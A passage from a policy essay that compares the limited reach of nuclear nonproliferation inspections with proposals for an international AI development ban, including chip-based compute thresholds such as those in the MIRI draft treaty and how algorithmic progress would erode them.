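Robichaud concludes that there are only nine nuclear-armed states because most governments weighed the benefits and drawbacks and decided against the bomb. *Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro, 2016) opens with a remark by Maximiano da Fonseca, Brazil's navy minister from 1979 to 1984, that building a bomb "would be stupid. We have no threats." His navy was secretly working on uranium enrichment at the time, so Brazil may have wanted the option of a bomb more than the bomb itself.

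But demand was low partly because of pressure. Bell et al. (2023) cite research showing that the United States coerced or persuaded West Germany, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan to give up their nuclear programmes, and that the prospect of sanctions deterred other states from starting one. American and Soviet allies also got military protection in return for staying non-nuclear. The treaty may also have helped. The CIA had expected that, even if China refused to sign, an agreement would make other non-signatories hesitate and strengthen opponents of the bomb inside those countries.

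Whatever its causes, low demand kept the inspectors' job small, but it does not explain why they did that job so narrowly. Japan separates plutonium and has had some of the heaviest IAEA inspection in the world, yet the inspectors there still look at nuclear material and not at Japanese politics. That limit must come from their mandate.

### Nobody could make money from the bomb

Unlike nuclear power stations, nuclear weapons cannot earn money. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, includes the balance between public and private uses among the traits that matter for governing a technology. The nuclear ban had to restrain at most a few dozen governments, and no industry lobbied against it in the hope of selling bombs.

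Peaceful nuclear explosions were the closest that nuclear explosives came to a commercial use. In the 1960s engineers hoped to use them to dig canals and release natural gas, and Article V of the NPT provided for sharing the benefits. The Soviet Union carried out more than a hundred such explosions, but no commercial industry developed. If one had, inspectors would have had to distinguish nuclear explosives meant for mining from those meant for military use.

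Vaynman and Volpe (2023) write in *Dual Use Deception* that almost every technology has both civilian and military uses, and that governments that want to stop an arms race also want to keep the civilian benefits. Nuclear technology has this problem too, for example at enrichment plants, but few companies and state bodies run such plants.

Control reached further when private profit was involved. A single smuggling ring, A. Q. Khan's, was enough to extend the rules to individuals. A product that thousands of firms wanted to make would have required far more policing, so the limited role of private profit is one of the strongest alternatives to the view that the rules' design kept control from spreading.

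### The great powers kept theirs

The five nuclear-weapon states kept their arsenals under the NPT. They only had to restrain others, and they had selfish reasons to do so.

In January 1965, three months after China's first nuclear test, the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation told President Lyndon Johnson that Indian or Japanese bombs might seem a useful counterweight to China's, but that it expected them to prompt further proliferation in countries such as Pakistan, Israel and Egypt. In 1987 State Department planners warned that the spread of nuclear weapons and missiles could reduce the superpowers' influence over world events, according to *A subtle call to greatness* (Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland, 2025).

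In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), the American political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman treat the regime as partly a cartel. They argue that the United States and the Soviet Union had to work together to coerce states that would not comply, because neither wanted to bear the burden alone or restrain its own allies while the other did nothing. But the superpowers could sustain this coercion only if most states complied willingly, in return for something. Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or obey the NPT. The data supported it, and they concluded that the regime had substantially reduced proliferation, which earlier studies had doubted.

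Coe and Vaynman trace the collusion to France's behaviour in NATO and China's break with the Soviet Union. In *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux, 2017), the historian Leopoldo Nuti gives more weight to Soviet fears of a nuclear-armed West Germany and to the Soviet Union's growing nuclear parity with the United States, which pushed both sides to stabilise Europe. He also thinks both governments put the Cold War ahead of nonproliferation whenever the two conflicted.

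In *The Nonproliferation Complex*, Craig and Ruzicka (2013) accept that the great powers benefit from nonproliferation, but argue that it has become a "permanent justification for intervention and war". Their main example is the invasion of Iraq.

The self-interest of the great powers made the ban easier to enforce, because no one had to search the countries with the most weapons and the most to hide. But it doesn't explain why control was mild for everybody else. Great powers that only want to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons can leave those countries' internal politics alone, but they have no reason to do so once one of those powers also wants a different government in Iraq or Iran.

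### Rivals would not build a strong authority

Craig and Ruzicka also explain why the superpowers never created a body strong enough to be dangerous. Each would have disarmed only if it was certain that the other had, and only an authority above both could have provided that certainty. Such an authority would have amounted to a world state, and the two rivals could never have agreed on its political and economic system.

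Rivalry also gave smaller states room to refuse. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States wanted Pakistan's help. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, said that the United States still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being".

If this explanation is right and rivalry was holding control back, control should have grown after the Cold War ended. Craig and colleagues argue that it did. Between 1980 and 1989, 28 states joined the NPT, while 51 joined in the 1990s. The White House's national security strategy mentioned the spread of weapons of mass destruction three times in 1987 and 31 times in 1991. The American delegation to the NPT's review conference grew from 25 people in 1985 to 58 in 1995, when Vice-President Al Gore led it.

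The United States also pressured particular governments. It imposed sanctions on China over its dealings with Pakistan and Iran, and made nuclear cooperation depend on China joining the NPT, which it did in 1992. The Argentine diplomat Julio Carasales attributed his country's decision to join in 1995 partly to strong American pressure and the disappearance of the rival blocs. That year the United States also won the treaty's indefinite extension, which the two superpowers together had failed to get in the 1960s.

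The end of rivalry does not explain all of this growth. Many of the new members were newly formed countries, such as those that emerged from the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia. The discovery of Iraq's secret programme gave governments a separate reason to strengthen inspections, one they would probably have had even if the Soviet Union had survived. Overall, though, the timing supports Craig and colleagues.

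Pressure on countries grew in the 1990s, but it was mostly pressure to accept the same narrow ban. Argentina and Brazil had to admit nuclear inspectors, but no one used the NPT to run their economies. The limits on the IAEA's mandate outlasted the rivalry that had helped produce them, which is good evidence that the design itself mattered. Other countries' nuclear weapons also continued to restrain the United States. Craig and colleagues say it could not impose its own peace on the world, partly because several likely opponents had arsenals it could not destroy.

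Rivalry has since returned. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, published in January 2026, warns that competition between the United States, China and Russia is eroding the regime. The distrust that prevents a world authority can therefore also keep the great powers from enforcing the ban.

### Inspection can give too much away

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains more exactly why inspection stays limited. A country has to reveal enough to show that it is not cheating, but inspectors may also learn where its defences are weak, and its rival can use that information to attack. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

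Their mathematical model has two states. One could secretly build weapons, and the other would like to stop it by offering a reward. The first state will keep the deal if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here k is the cost of trying to build the weapons, λ is the chance that an attempt succeeds in a given period, and G is what the state would gain from success compared with being punished. S is the value of the deal that the other state can take away, and τ is the chance that the other state detects an attempt. The factor δ is slightly below 1 because both states care a little less about the future than the present. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the expected profit. The state loses the deal if its attempt succeeds and becomes obvious, or if the attempt fails and the other state detects it.

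Suppose that λ is 0.1, k is 1, G is 50 and S is 20, and that δ is close enough to 1 to ignore. Cheating then brings an expected profit of 4, and an 11 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter it. If the weapon is twice as valuable, so that G is 100, the required chance rises to 39 per cent. Spies and satellites alone might provide an 11 per cent chance of detection, but reaching 39 per cent might require inspectors.

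This calculation sets the minimum amount of openness. The trade-off sets a maximum, beyond which the inspecting state would learn so much that it would rather attack than keep the deal. If the minimum is above the maximum, no agreement is possible. If inspections reveal nothing of military use, there is no maximum, so some deal is always possible however tempting it is to cheat.

Coe and Vaynman checked the model against what officials believed at the time in three settings. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to see. They could not agree to limit aircraft, because factories could switch from civilian planes to bombers, and checking compliance would have required inspectors. Britain refused to admit any, partly because they would have seen how low its military stocks were. The head of its navy ministry called this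 the "bareness of the cupboard".

In the early 1980s the United States proposed letting inspectors visit any Soviet or American missile site at any time, then realised it could not accept such inspections itself. The treaty the two countries signed in 1987 relied on narrower inspections, including a factory sensor that could identify banned missiles without revealing the secrets of permitted ones.

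Iraq is their example of a trade-off too severe for any deal. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors could not rule out a secret programme without also learning how to reach him. Meanwhile, the United States was helping people who wanted to overthrow him. Captured recordings show Saddam and his officials discussing this danger.

Coe and Vaynman go too far when they claim that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspection and there would have been no war. The American government wanted Saddam removed, not only disarmed, so perhaps no inspection would have satisfied it. Coe and Vaynman also chose their cases for variety, so the cases can show that the trade-off mattered in very different circumstances but not how often it decides the outcome. In a 2026 book, Vaynman adds that leadership changes and social unrest can make rivals willing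 to sign arms control agreements, sometimes with intensive inspection and sometimes with very little.

The theory is most useful for nuclear control in showing how the choice of what to ban affects where inspectors must go. A ban on making fissile material requires inspections at a few large plants, which usually hold few other secrets. A ban on turning that material into bombs would require searches of many military bases, because the work is small in scale, quick and easy to disguise as ordinary explosives testing. The 2015 deal with Iran therefore provided thorough monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but little monitoring of military sites.

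The theory thus supports the design explanation but also changes it. Governments would often accept only narrow inspection, so broad schemes of control mostly failed before they began. However, governments were protecting their own secrets, and a dictator can refuse foreign inspectors for this reason while still spying on every citizen.

### Occasional failure was bearable

Since Kennedy made his forecast, five countries have joined the four nuclear powers of the time and kept their weapons. That is a success compared with what he predicted, but a ban that had to work every time would have failed repeatedly.

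Governments could tolerate those failures because another small arsenal did not end the world or let its owner control the world. The CIA judged in 1963 that the proliferation it expected over the next ten years would "almost certainly not upset global power relations", though it worried about accidents and about local crises drawing in the major powers. A new nuclear power would still face others with far more bombs, which limited what it could gain.

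Because governments could tolerate some failures, it was reasonable for them to accept inspections that a patient cheater might get past. Finding every secret workshop would have required much more searching for a fairly small improvement in safety. When leaders decided they could not risk a single failure, as the American government did over Iraq in 2003, they were willing to go much further. Tolerance of failure therefore did more to keep inspection mild than is usually recognized, even though nobody wrote it into a treaty.

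The right to leave the treaty seems to have restrained the regime less than the need for each state's consent to new duties. In principle, a regime whose members can withdraw has to keep its demands modest, but only North Korea has announced its withdrawal, and the consequences of following it have become more serious. The non-nuclear-weapon states had a better bargaining tool before 1995, when they could still refuse to extend the treaty. Inspectors' powers grew in the years after these states gave up this tool, but the Additional Protocol remained optional.

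### Where the limits were missing

Comparing different parts of nuclear control shows what happened when some of the limiting features were absent.

| | Ordinary safeguards | Iraq, 1991–2003 | American nuclear secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials control | Nuclear material and the plants that handle it | Weapons, factories, records and imports | Knowledge |
| Limits on the mandate | One purpose and agreed places | Access almost anywhere, and demands beyond weapons | One subject, but anyone who knows about it |
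| Who enforces it | Other governments | The Security Council and a few powerful members | The person's own government |
| Freedom to refuse | States can decline the Protocol or leave the NPT | Refusal brought sanctions and air strikes | None, except through the courts |
| How far control went | Nuclear plants and their staff | Ordinary trade, oil income and some private homes | Publishing, friendships and political opinions |

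Control widened in both places where limits were missing, as the design explanation predicts. But we can't tell from Iraq which limit mattered most, because almost all of them disappeared together. Iraq had also badly wanted a bomb, had just lost a war, and faced a briefly united Security Council, so every explanation in this section, including those unrelated to design, would predict unusually heavy control there.

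Secrecy gives a clearer result. American law on Restricted Data still covered only one subject, and hardly any private citizen wanted to build a bomb. The main change was that officials were trying to control knowledge, which has no chokepoint. Vermeer finds that in other technologies, too, non-physical assets are far harder to govern than physical ones. The comparison is imperfect because a government that already has the bomb has more secrets to protect and can act directly against its own citizens.

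A chokepoint does not prevent intrusive surveillance by itself, though. Kerr-McGee's plutonium workers handled a scarce physical material, but the company, whose managers lacked the limited mandate of IAEA inspectors, still pried into their private lives. Controlling a material reduces the number of people worth watching, but only a limited mandate protects the people who work with it.

South Africa shows the importance of consent. After dismantling its bombs, it joined the NPT in 1991 and let IAEA inspectors go almost anywhere to check its account. The inspections were very intrusive, but no outside body took over the country's trade or finances as a result. The government had already chosen to disarm, so the inspectors only had to verify that it had done so.

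These comparisons suggest that low demand and the lack of private profit explain why the world needed so little nuclear control, while the chokepoint and the mandate explain why inspectors did not use their access for other purposes. Neither pair could easily have replaced the other. If sixty governments and a large industry had been trying to build bombs, even a well-designed inspectorate would have come under pressure to search more places and question more people.

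### One regime and eighty years

This conclusion rests on one regime over about eighty years, and there are more possible causes than separate cases. The causes also affected one another. Cold War rivalry prevented the world authority proposed in 1946, and commercial rivalry helped narrow the inspections agreed in the early 1970s. Because rivalry shaped the regime's design, rivalry and design are not fully separate explanations for why control stayed limited.

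After the First World War, the victors imposed intrusive inspections on defeated Germany. Coe and Vaynman report that both Britain and France thought the inspections worked, but the victors withdrew them in the 1920s. As in Iraq, the victors had imposed terms on a defeated country that they would not accept themselves. These two cases make it more plausible that the widest inspection powers follow military defeat and are hard to keep up afterwards.

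The choice of example is also biased. People compare AI with nuclear weapons partly because nuclear control turned out tolerably well. Someone who started with the long effort to ban narcotics, which are profitable and easy to hide, would expect an AI ban to bring much more policing.

Luck also played a part, because no terrorist has ever set off a nuclear weapon in a city. After such an attack, governments might have adopted the house searches and military rule that Ayres predicted in 1975, and the same treaty and inspectors would now seem much less reassuring.

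## Whether AI chips could serve as the point of control

An AI ban would lack two of the advantages that kept nuclear control small, since many governments want advanced AI and companies make money from it. It would therefore depend more on a chokepoint. Most people who propose restricting AI look for one in specialised chips, as Baker did.

### Why chips

Training an AI model means adjusting billions of numbers inside it until it performs well. Engineers measure the work in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, can do up to 989 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, about 23,000 H100s would need 100 days to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP (a one followed by 26 zeros). The chips alone would cost more than $700 million at 2025 prices.

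Very few firms can make AI chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) names Nvidia and Huawei as designers, and TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China as manufacturers. Scott Alexander, who writes that blog, contributed to Plan A, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released in July 2026. The plan proposes that the United States and China check each other's AI work and delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, until 2040. They would start by telling the chip factories to sell only to licensed customers.

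Most of the chips then go into data centres, the largest of which use as much electricity as a power station produces. About 99 per cent of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments could declare to one another, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview about Plan A.

Rules on chip factories need not affect many people. Scott Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) compares them with American controls on addictive medicines such as Xanax. Drug factories and pharmacies have to register and accept inspections, which is a nuisance for doctors and patients but has not produced a police state. Alexander adds that the US government adopted several chip rules in January 2026, including identity checks on buyers, and that hardly anyone noticed. But he also mentions cocaine, whose ban led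 to armed raids, street searches and drug cartels. Regulating chips is more like regulating Xanax than banning cocaine as long as a few large companies make everything a banned project needs.

Inspectors would find hidden chips harder to detect than hidden plutonium in one respect, because chips give off no radiation and leave no particles to wipe off a wall. Smugglers already move chips in bulk. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China by the end of 2025 in violation of American export controls. (An H100-equivalent is any set of chips as fast as one H100.) The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power.

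The smugglers were evading American rules that China had never accepted. Under a joint ban, the Chinese government would also be looking for the chips, unless it was hiding them itself. Plan A estimates that the two sides could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, partly through the manufacturers' customer records. But Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about two million H100-equivalents, so the untraced 1.5 per cent would be about 30,000, enough for a training run of 10^26 FLOP in eleven weeks. The AI Futures Project accounts for a secret project on that scale and calculates that it would still need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

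### The limits in the MIRI draft

The most detailed attempt to set a legal limit based on chips is a model treaty from November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods.

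The MIRI draft agreement sets these limits:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that already exists, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Needs advance approval, with monitoring |
| Training below 10^22 FLOP | Free |
| Keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together | Only at monitored sites |

The limit on chips makes the limits on training enforceable. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would own that many. At half their peak speed, the sixteen chips would take four years to reach 10^24 FLOP, which is too slow for most people trying to cheat. They would reach 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks, but training on that scale is mostly harmless if the thresholds are right.

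Scher and colleagues chose low thresholds because nobody knows how much computation it takes to train a dangerous model. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the proposed maximum. Scher and colleagues would rather have limited what a model can do, but no one can reliably predict that before training it. People could keep using existing AI, and the treaty's technical body could permit exceptions for technologies such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

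Chip controls have to be in place before anyone trains a dangerous model. Uranium has to be physically moved, but anyone with access to a trained model can copy it and send it across the world in hours. Scher and colleagues accept that if such a model existed, governments would have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it, and that this would be more invasive.

### How the limits erode

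Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with fewer operations. This algorithmic progress makes chips less effective as a point of control, because a given number of them can do more each year. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the operations needed fall by a factor of three each year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate a factor of about six in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

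Suppose a capability needs 10^24 FLOP on the day the ban begins. The time until someone can reach it with less than 10^22 FLOP, and so without telling anyone, is

years = ln(10^24 / 10^22) ÷ ln(yearly factor)

At threefold a year this is 4.6 ÷ 1.10, or about 4.2 years. At sixfold it is 4.6 ÷ 1.79, or about 2.6 years.

The limit on chips erodes at the same rate. To keep a cheat waiting four years for the same capability, governments would have to lower the limit of 16 H100-equivalents every year:

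| Years since the start | FLOP needed (threefold) | Chip limit (threefold) | FLOP needed (sixfold) | Chip limit (sixfold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 16 | 10^24 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 5.3 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 1.8 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 0.6 | 4.6 × 10^21 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 0.2 | 7.7 × 10^20 | 0.01 |

At the slower rate, the limit would fall below a single H100 within three years and into the range of a good gaming computer a year later. The draft also lets the head of the technical body lower the thresholds immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but only for thirty days, after which the United States and China would have to agree to keep them lower. The ban could therefore spread from data centres to university laboratories and then to homes without a new treaty.

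Nuclear inspectors have never faced such a rapid fall in the amount of material a bomb needs. The significant quantity of plutonium has stayed at 8 kg for decades. Bomb designers have learned to use less than the first bombs did, but physics limits how far they can reduce it. If the amount had fallen threefold a year, 80 grams, less than a teaspoonful, would have been enough after 4.2 years. Centrifuges made enrichment plants smaller and easier to hide, but they did not reduce the amount of uranium a bomb needs.

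Cheaper hardware adds to the problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that operations per dollar grow about 1.3-fold a year, and concludes that governments would have to monitor more and more computing power over time or monitor a great deal from the start. The MIRI draft counts the speed of chips, so better chips would not raise its limits, but they would let more people afford a forbidden run. If 10^24 FLOP cost $1 million at the start, 4.2 years of threefold annual algorithmic progress and 1.3-fold annual hardware progress would cut the cost of the same capability to about $3,300.

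Averages can also hide sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that a single invention, the transformer design used in modern language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate. Another such invention could undermine the limits before inspectors knew about it, and an approach to AI that needed few chips would avoid the limits altogether.

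### How fast the chokepoint is wearing away

Ho and colleagues made their estimate by using scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one scale of ability, then calculating how much less computing newer models needed to match older ones. They describe their result as higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. They acknowledge that reducing a model to one number is crude, since some models are much better at programming and others at handling images.

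Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. He reported that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that outsiders had usually overestimated the amount.

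This puts some of the world's best models no more than a hundred times above the MIRI draft's maximum. If research continued at the threefold rate, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need only 10^24 after 4.2 years and 10^22 after 8.4. At the sixfold rate, the same reductions would take 2.6 and 5.1 years. The high guesses are worrying in themselves, because governments would base the thresholds on similar estimates.

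In *backslashN's Shortform*, posted on the AI forum LessWrong the day after Kaplan's article, backslashN (2026) called the figure really bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power, and wondered whether unmonitored chips might already be dangerous. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Kaplan had described most of the Claude models and that the strongest ones may have used more. He wrote that what matters is how much computing power the dangerous capabilities need. Nesov's reading is more careful, but the figure still makes it more likely that a secret project could succeed with the chips it managed to hide.

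Progress may also have sped up. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined figures OpenAI had published on how badly 13 of its models predict a fixed set of computer code. The figures fell by about 0.022 a year between 2022 and early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast. Larger training runs could explain part of the fall, so it cannot be converted directly into a rate of erosion, but it is a reason not to treat threefold as an upper limit.

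OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed basing the limits on this kind of measurement, called loss. Companies would agree not to go below a certain loss until they understood their models better. Such a limit would not erode in the same way, because loss measures the result of training instead of the effort. Kaplan welcomes the idea but sees drawbacks. Loss also takes no account of the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write software. An inspector can count chips without access to the model, but has to test the model to learn its loss. Limits on loss could help inside a monitored data centre but would not help find an unmonitored one.

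Other research suggests that small-scale cheats would gain less than these rates imply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared a modern language model with an older design that lacked the improvements made since 2017. It found that, at small scales, the improvements that work equally well at any size had little combined benefit. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a new design makes training only 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP but four times as efficient at 10^25. If many of the gains work like this, someone with a few hidden chips would not get the full benefit of discoveries that large companies made for large training runs.

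A ban would also slow the search for better algorithms. The threefold and sixfold estimates describe years in which companies were spending enormous sums and could try their ideas in ever larger runs. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a limit on chips would restrict that research too. The main uncertainty is how much progress would slow. If it fell to 1.5 times a year, the gap between 10^24 and 10^22 would last about 11 years, and if it fell to 1.1 times a year, the gap would last about 48 years.

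### The police-state argument

Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, argued in 2023 that an indefinite pause on AI would probably end in a worldwide police state, because nothing less could make it last.

Barnett used an estimate of how much computing the human brain does to suggest that it should eventually be possible to train an AI of human ability with about 10^24 FLOP, which cost roughly $1 million at the time. That price would keep falling. The price of computing had halved every two or three years since 1945, so even if a ban made chips ten times as expensive, they would return to their earlier price in about a decade. Algorithms were improving faster than hardware, often through the work of small groups who shared their ideas online.

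Meanwhile, any country that broke the ban could become immensely rich. Barnett compared such a country to a tax haven. Tax havens have survived years of government efforts to get rid of them because their host countries profit from them, and AI promises far larger profits. He concluded that stopping every country and small group for more than a few decades would take something like a world government, with the power to police research and what most people consider free speech. He added that such a government would do lasting damage to institutions and culture, even if it later lifted the ban.

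The argument about hardware is the weakest. Better chips come from a few enormous factories, so a ban that controlled those factories could slow or stop chip improvement. The comparison with tax havens also holds only if control of the factories has already failed. A tax haven needs little more than a law and some banks, but an AI haven would need thousands of chips from foreign factories, which other governments could refuse to supply.

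Algorithmic progress is harder to dismiss. Suggesting that 10^24 FLOP might be enough for human-level AI was bold in 2023, but it is less so now that some of the leading models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Once a home computer can train a dangerous model, governments must either let the ban fail or monitor home computers. Supporters of restrictions largely accept this. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. Alexander writes that entirely stopping the spread of cheap dangerous AI "could require authoritarian-seeming interventions".

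Barnett called his conclusion uncertain, did not accuse supporters of a pause of wanting a police state, and said he would prefer one to an AI catastrophe that was clearly imminent. He objected to an indefinite ban. Plan A avoids much of this objection by treating the ban as temporary. It would let AI advance under supervision from the early 2030s, partly because the AI Futures Project expects any deal to become unenforceable within a few decades.

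### Interviewing the researchers

MIRI wants a ban that could last for decades, so its draft agreement would prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no alternative, because better algorithms would otherwise keep improving AI however few chips anyone had.

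They think governments could enforce the research ban without watching everybody, since probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. Governments would interview these researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would keep a list of approved training methods. Anyone running a training project between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to show the code, and an unfamiliar method would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research.

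The list of methods is the best part of the scheme, because inspectors would use it to look for forbidden ideas at sites they already visit. But they would miss an idea that someone tests on fewer than 16 H100-equivalents or only works out on paper. To find it, governments would have to control knowledge, through the interviews and the informers. Scher and colleagues correctly cite the restrictions on nuclear research as a precedent, but it is not a very reassuring one. American nuclear secrecy shows how easily the control of knowledge leads to questions about people's friends and politics.

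Tens of thousands of people is far more than the 430 technical staff from Iraq's old nuclear programme whose names the government gave to inspectors. The group would also be hard to define. Physicists cannot make a bomb from their knowledge alone, but a capable programmer with a rented computer can try out a training method in an afternoon. Students would keep joining the group unless universities stopped teaching the subject.

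AI models may increasingly do AI research themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company delegates a growing share of AI development to its own models, and that its engineers now deliver eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. More code does not necessarily mean more discoveries, but if AI models can do much of the research, interviews with human experts will miss a lot of it. Inspectors have some chance of detecting this research because the models need chips to run, though a small unmonitored cluster can run an existing model even if it is too small to have trained it.

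Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse parts of their plan, including the tracking of researchers, but argue that the present course is more dangerous for freedom because a private company could build superintelligence and leave one to ten people in control of it. They also suggest keeping the powers narrow, putting them under several countries' control and making them transparent. The comparison will persuade people who think superintelligence is close, but others will see the research ban as just a large new power over what people may investigate.

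By the three tests, the ban would be narrow in scope, since it concerns one field. Its reach would be much worse than that of nuclear safeguards, because it would apply to individuals who may own nothing more dangerous than a laptop. Their ability to contest it would depend on their own country's courts.

### The precedent of nuclear power

Jeffrey Heninger's *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (2023) argues that governments might not need to pursue researchers, because the researchers would leave the field. The paper replies to Barnett and others who expect a long ban to end in tyranny. Its main example is American nuclear power.

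In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission projected that nuclear plants would supply 55.8 per cent of the country's electricity by 2000. They have supplied about 20 per cent since the late 1980s. Regulators kept adding requirements until new plants became uneconomical, and almost no company started building one between 1978 and 2013. Heninger suggests that someone who heard in 1978 that construction would nearly stop might have expected a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a world authority to enforce it. Instead, the nuclear industry stagnated while the rest of the economy kept growing.

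The stagnation also spread beyond the United States. Heninger points out that countries still building reactors use types developed by 1970. An experimental molten-salt reactor in China, for example, follows an American one that ran from 1965 to 1969. He argues that this happened because innovation clusters in a few places that combine money, skilled people and the hope of profit, and when regulation breaks up a cluster, it seldom re-forms in a country with looser rules. He therefore expects algorithmic progress to slow dramatically under a long AI ban, as talent and capital move to other industries.

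Heninger's evidence counters the claim that only a police state can hold back a technology. Nobody had to interview reactor designers or forbid them to think about new reactors. His other examples include geoengineering research, which opposition from scientists and activists has largely prevented, and human genetic modification, which one researcher in China tried before he was arrested.

But nuclear power makes the task look easier than it would be for AI. The industry struggled for reasons besides regulation, including high interest rates and slower growth in electricity demand. Utilities could also supply the same electricity by burning coal or gas, while governments and companies may find no such substitute for advanced AI. Heninger acknowledges that people can do AI research remotely, that finished software is easy to send anywhere, and that simple economic models predict large gains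 for whoever adopts powerful AI. He replies that politicians hear such promises about many technologies and cannot be sure which to believe. That reply was more convincing in 2023 than it is now that AI companies earn large sums.

Under the MIRI draft, people could keep using existing AI, so companies would also keep employing engineers to run the models and make them cheaper. Those engineers would understand much of what a secret project needed to know, and a government that wanted to cheat could pay a few hundred of them to continue developing AI. Heninger notes that the Soviet Union went on developing biological weapons after signing a treaty against them.

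His argument requires a large slowdown. Most of his examples lasted about 50 years, and for the MIRI limits to last that long without tightening, algorithmic progress would have to fall from at least threefold a year to less than 10 per cent a year. Reactor design shows that progress in a field can almost stop, but not that it would do so in a field where a single person can run useful experiments on cheap equipment.

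An exodus of researchers and a research ban could reinforce each other. If most experts left for other work, governments would have fewer people to interview and could more easily notice a small group that stayed. For a ban of ten or fifteen years, a partial exodus might be enough by itself. Heninger doubts that a police state would do better over a thousand years, because any institution has to convince each new generation that it is worth keeping.

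### Phones, laptops and gaming cards

Whether a chip ban reaches ordinary people depends on what their own devices can do. According to Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten, Plan A estimates that someone would have to link 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers to train one frontier model. Small chips waste much of their power waiting for data from one another. The largest successful training run on scattered machines reached only about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale, and it used proper AI chips. Alexander thinks the Chinese government might conceivably take over enough devices to train a frontier model, but could not do it secretly.

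Laptops therefore don't need to be licensed for now, but the estimate is for a frontier model using today's methods. If the number of operations needed fell threefold a year, 0.05 to 0.1 per cent of the devices would be enough for the same capability after 4.2 years. That is still millions of machines, but criminals have hijacked that many before, though mostly for simpler jobs such as sending spam.

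The line between consumer chips and AI chips is also not entirely clear. The best gaming graphics cards are probably less than ten times slower than an H100, so Alexander's reassurance that a device costing less than $40,000 does not contain an H100 leaves out chips that may come fairly close. If such a card has a fifth of an H100's speed, a building with more than 80 of them would exceed the MIRI draft's limit. The limit applies to computing power whatever the chips are used for, so it could cover an animation studio or a large gaming centre, though not a family with several computers.

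Plan A addresses the growth of consumer hardware. At current rates, the total computing power of phones and computers would double by the mid-2030s, or sooner if AI made the economy grow faster. If it seemed likely to pass about twice the present level, governments could cap production and let manufacturers trade permits. They could also require new chip designs that cannot train AI, and exempt those from the cap. Alexander expects buyers to pay something like a tax until the new chips arrive, and says that people would keep the devices they already owned.

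Both measures would apply to factories, much as the nuclear suppliers' lists do, and neither would require home inspections. They would work only if manufacturers could build a chip that runs games and ordinary software well but is useless for training AI, even after skilled people try to bypass the restriction. Billions of older devices would also remain in use for years, and better algorithms would make them more capable.

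## Who would enforce an AI ban, and over what

A ban that relies on a chokepoint still needs rules for who acts against a cheat and how much inspectors may see. In the nuclear regime, governments kept the use of force to themselves and confined inspectors to nuclear matters. The MIRI draft and Plan A would also leave enforcement to governments, but they divide power among those governments very differently.

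### A council of two

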